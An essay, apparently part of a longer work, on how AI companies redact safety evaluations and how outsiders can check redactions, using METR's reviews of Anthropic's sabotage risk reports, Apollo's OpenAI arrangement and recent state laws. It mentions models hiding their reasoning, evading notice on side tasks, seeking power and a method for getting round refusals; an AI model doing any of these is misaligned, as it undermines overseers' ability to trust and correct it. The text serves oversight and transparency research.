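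Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. This is nearly the opposite of silent exit, which stops an evaluator from telling readers why the evidence is incomplete. Apollo also announced its two reports in advance, so readers will notice if one never appears.

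Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or speaking loosely. In the invented exchange, it would hardly harm Padgett's report, because he could try Falk's trick on the model himself and publish the result. But if Falk told him that Brightwater's managers had known about the problem for months, he probably couldn't prove it without the company's help. If Brightwater declined to confirm it, readers might learn only that the company had declined to confirm an unspecified claim.

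OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. But after OpenAI's firings in September, some employees may not want to approach an evaluator if OpenAI has to know.

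Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say on so much. OpenAI chooses the staff and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. It also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

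I think the objection is much stronger against these limits on access than against the redaction terms. Apollo can tell readers about a passage OpenAI made it cut, and list the questions it couldn't assess, but it can't warn them about a document it didn't know existed.

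## How outsiders can check a redaction

An evaluator inside a company reads at least some of what the company withholds. Everyone else has to judge a redaction without seeing the missing passage, so they depend on what others tell them about it. An editor can say where the passage was, why it was removed and roughly what it said, and can ask someone who has read it to vouch for the redaction.

Suppose Brightwater removes all of Ines Falk's last line from the invented exchange, including both her method for getting around the model's refusals and her opinion that it wasn't safe.

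| What Brightwater provides | What the reader sees in place of the line | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A mark | "Passage removed" | That Brightwater made no other cuts |
| A reason | "Passage removed to prevent misuse" | That this was the real reason |
| A summary | "Falk described a way round the refusals and gave her opinion of the model" | That the summary covers everything important |
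| Someone to vouch for the cut | "An outside reader has seen this passage and considers the cut fair" | The outside reader's judgement and independence |

The summary in the third row is accurate but leaves out that Falk's opinion was unfavourable. Brightwater could have included that without giving away her method.

Marking cuts can also mislead readers. A reader who finds three marked cuts in a transcript will assume that the rest is complete. If the editor made a fourth cut without marking it, that reader is worse off than someone who saw only a general notice, like GiveWell's in 2021, and stayed suspicious throughout. Marking works best when somebody with the full text confirms that the editor marked every cut.

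### The four criteria

Anthropic arranged for this kind of confirmation in 2025. It gave METR its pilot sabotage report both with and without the planned redactions, and asked for public comments under four headings:

1. **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic had cut, and how much.
2. **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave the public.
3. **Balance:** whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
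4. **Materiality:** whether any cut mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

A cut can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, a training method may be a genuine trade secret, which justifies the cut, but also the only evidence for a safety claim, which makes it material. The third criterion differs from the others because it requires a value judgement. METR can report what a passage contains better than any outsider can, but it has no special authority on how much secrecy society should accept.

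The fourth criterion is narrower than it looks, because a passage could matter a great deal to a sceptical reader even if METR agreed with the claim it supported. In practice, METR answered a broader question by telling readers which cuts were material to its overall assessment.

The cuts were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred. Anthropic said it made the cuts to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that the missing material fit those reasons. METR thought publishing the details would plausibly help competitors, while the gain for transparency or safety would be marginal or even negative.

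METR did want the public report to include more about one subject. Part of the case for low risk was that Claude Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 wasn't dramatically more capable than Opus 4. Anthropic had redacted the evidence for this, so METR recommended a summary. Anthropic then stated in the final report that it had given METR some details of how Opus 4.1 differed and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. METR agreed with keeping the details and the estimate out of the public version, and said these were the only material redactions.

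Readers learned from the change only that the evidence existed and that METR had seen it, not what it showed. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, so a reader who relied on METR here was also relying on Anthropic's arithmetic.

Someone who has the full text can also ask questions about it, which can expose mistakes that even careful marking of redactions would not. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

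A second set of readers worked for Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that this internal team and METR both saw evidence that isn't in the public text, and that both endorsed the overall conclusion but doubted some of the arguments. Employees probably know better than outsiders where a weakness might be, but they have more to lose by pointing it out.

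### Labels and private answers

METR used the same four criteria for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6. This time there were five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic labelled four "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons".

METR quibbled with two of the labels. One of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought the fifth label should have mentioned operational security (protecting the company's own defences) as well as public safety. These are small points, but readers can judge a cut only by its label, and "public safety" alone suggests that the company had nothing to gain from the cut.

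METR accepted all five cuts. It thought publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and wouldn't greatly improve the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside, but didn't identify the passage, so readers don't know which one to ask Anthropic about.

The private correspondence between METR and Anthropic probably mattered more than the five cuts. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic's answers led it to drop some objections and soften others. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have put those answers in its report, but it tried to show where they had influenced its own opinion. It also passed on some answers that Anthropic's report had left out. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the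 tasks, and a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems.

METR also reworded one minor criticism during Anthropic's publication review to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training, and it told readers about the change. The criticism was presumably that these differences are too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the new one. If so, the rewording removed only confidential details and left METR's conclusion intact.

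METR (2026) published two reviews side by side, one of the report Anthropic first submitted in February and one of a revised draft from March. The second review drops two significant issues and six minor ones. Readers can therefore see which issues disappeared during the process, whereas the 2025 review gave only the number. METR recommends the first review because it shows what METR thought of the report as originally submitted.

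### Evidence that never had a mark

In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of another Anthropic report on the risk that AI might automate scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains almost nothing about redactions, because Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any. This was the most open of the three documents, judged by the scope of its cuts.

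In one case, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey of 16 employees, and published only a summary of the survey results. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have published more. The missing material wasn't redacted, but readers were equally unable to check it.

The survey shows how much can go wrong in a summary. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed that Opus 4.6 met a certain threshold, which was roughly that it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if engineers made modest improvements to its tools. METR obtained the questions and some information about what happened afterwards:

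- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as not believing it.
- Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant.
- One of those five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person among the noes.

METR suggested saying that one participant hadn't directly answered and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, had put the chance below 50%. That wording is much less reassuring than "none". METR (2026) rated the miscount a significant issue in its original review, but removed the issue from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

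Anthropic let METR print all this without redactions, so it evidently didn't consider the details too sensitive to publish. Perhaps Anthropic left them out to keep the report short. But METR had no occasion to ask about the omission under the four criteria, which apply only to cuts that a company has identified.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It said it had relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any important field.

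### Asking Claude to look for omissions

To find an unmarked omission, somebody has to compare the published text with the company's records. Anthropic gave this job to one of its own models for its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew.

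Claude took 24 minutes. It began by declaring its conflict of interest as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models", and called the section it had reviewed candid and largely faithful. Then it made some criticisms, which Anthropic published:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the report relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
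- Anthropic had completely removed an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether its models were aligned. Claude thought that a version without the sensitive details could have appeared, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

It also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued both for and against raising the official level of misalignment risk from very low to low.

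Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway. The Next Web doesn't report Anthropic saying anything similar about the missing incident. That criticism is the most relevant to redaction, and it was presumably one of the easier ones to act on, since Claude had already suggested how.

The check was useful because, without it, outsiders might not have known how important the missing incident was. Claude could also search records that a company would hesitate to show outsiders, and it made several statements that Anthropic's public relations staff would probably not have volunteered.

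Claude's objections deserve more weight than its praise, because Anthropic chose the model, the instructions and the records, and a company that disliked the result could run the check again. Suppose Claude has a 50% chance of noticing an unfair cut on each run, independently of the other runs. If a company ran the check five times and published only the mildest review, there would be about a 3% chance (0.5^5) that the published review mentioned the cut. Anthropic published an embarrassing review, so any such selection didn't remove all the criticism. But if a future review finds nothing wrong, readers should want to know how many times the company ran the check.

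Another problem is that the report was about whether Claude models might secretly work against people. If they did, a Claude model would be a poor choice to look for evidence that had been left out. The check may therefore help readers judge whether Anthropic's staff were honest, but it is weak evidence that the model is. A model from a competing company would have less of a conflict of interest, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to give it access to its Slack.

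Claude reads much faster than people do, but 24 minutes is probably not long enough for it to go through everything relevant in a large company's messages and code. If Claude doesn't mention an omission, it may not have looked in the right place.

An outside audit would answer some of these objections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the power to request an external review of the company's risk report but hadn't used it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should next time. He took the report as moderately good news overall, assuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which nothing in a published report can confirm.

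METR's *Updates* lists later reviews of the misalignment section on 20 October and the automated research section on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methods in October but agreed that the risk was low. METR had reached much the same conclusions in March and May.

### Redaction summary statements

A single statement covering all redactions can help readers of a long report who don't want to judge every cut separately. METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the Frontier Risk Report on four companies. METR wrote that, except where the text explicitly noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If the companies had removed something important that the text didn't mention, METR would have had to qualify the statement.

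This is convenient for readers, who can go straight to the noted exceptions. But it relies mostly on METR's judgment of what is important, which METR admitted was subjective. An outsider might have needed a detail that METR could do without because it had seen stronger evidence in private.

Small cuts can also add up. A report might lose ten independent pieces of evidence for a worrying claim, each of which would have multiplied a reader's odds on the claim by 1.2. An evaluator could reasonably decide that none was important by itself. Together they would have multiplied the odds by about 6 (1.2^10), enough to take a reader from 50% confidence to 86%. A summary statement should therefore cover the combined effect of the cuts as well as the effect of each one. METR's wording could cover both, but readers can't tell whether METR considered the cuts together.

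From August to October 2026, METR staff studied how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its AI research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Drawing on METR's account, Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

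*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints much of METR's report in German, including its redaction statement. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that might help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, which they did. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that the table and other notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

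The public version includes some evidence that Anthropic's models had been improving faster, at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on a combined index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also said it had seen no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this claim. Mowshowitz suspects that METR published only the part of the argument it had permission to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check this from the public version.

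This kind of conclusion is also harder to vouch for than those of 2025. METR explained that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it all together. A trustworthy reader can more or less report a single clear fact from a hidden passage, but when the people who have seen everything still disagree, the public would learn a lot from seeing how they weighed the evidence. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such important questions.

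Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them in exchange for having a report. He also supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version, which would add readers Anthropic hadn't chosen.

### What the law requires

California and New York have passed laws on when an AI company may redact its safety documents. California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish documents about how they manage serious risks. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

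A developer that redacts information must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the cut allows. It must also keep the redacted information for five years.

The clause does not permit a company to redact text because it is embarrassing or because readers might misunderstand it. But the company writes its own justification, so it can still describe an embarrassing fact as a trade secret. The clause doesn't expressly require a mark at each cut, so a company might try to comply with a general note at the top. It also doesn't appoint anyone to read the full text. The duty to keep that text is useful because an investigator or a court can compare the two versions only if both still exist, and a company that expects such a comparison has some reason to write an honest justification.

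The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 let companies redact their safety plans to protect public safety, trade secrets and the privacy of employees or customers. They could also redact information that the law already controlled or kept confidential. The definition of these "appropriate redactions" didn't require companies to explain them. But the state's attorney general and its homeland security division could ask for the plan with only the redactions required by federal law. The company had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deployed the model and for five years afterward.

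New York has since amended the act to follow California's much more closely. The two approaches would work well together, because the public can learn from an explanation what to ask about, and an official with the full text can check whether the explanation is true. But officials may lack the expertise to notice that a technical cut is material, and they usually can't tell the public what they read.

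### What a forum editor could borrow

Neither law covers a debate on LessWrong, and volunteer editors won't commission a review from METR. But most of the useful practices take little effort. An editor can mark a cut and give the reason in a few seconds, which would have been enough to clarify what "partially redacted" meant in Yudkowsky's 2021 chat.

A summary takes more thought, because the editor has to keep any conclusion that isn't itself dangerous. It might read: "Here A described an experiment that changed B's mind about how soon AGI will arrive. We have removed the method." Readers would then understand why B argued differently afterward.

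A forum can often find someone to vouch for a cut more easily than a company can. In a debate between two named people, each has already read everything the other wrote. If A wants to cut a passage, B can confirm that the editor has marked every cut and that the summary is fair, and B has a good reason to object if A is hiding a lost argument. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that METR depends on the companies for access and free use of their models, whereas B usually depends on A for much less.

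Relying on a participant to check a redaction fails when both participants want the same passage cut, and it doesn't work in an anonymous chat unless one of the speakers comes forward. In these cases the editor needs an outside reader, preferably someone who disagrees with the person asking for the cut. If the passage is an information hazard, each extra reader adds a little risk, so one is probably enough.

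Editors can ask an AI model to compare the full and shortened texts. This costs almost nothing and could catch honest mistakes, such as a reply that no longer makes sense. But an editor who pastes a dangerous idea into a commercial chatbot sends it to an AI company, so the method suits cuts made for privacy or length better than cuts made for safety. Even then, editors should remove private details before pasting the text.

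An editor can also keep the full log, as California requires of companies, and note who holds it. Interviewers who promised to delete their recordings can't do this, and they should keep that promise. Storing the log of a typed debate is free, and someone can use it to check the cut years later, when the people involved may no longer mind.
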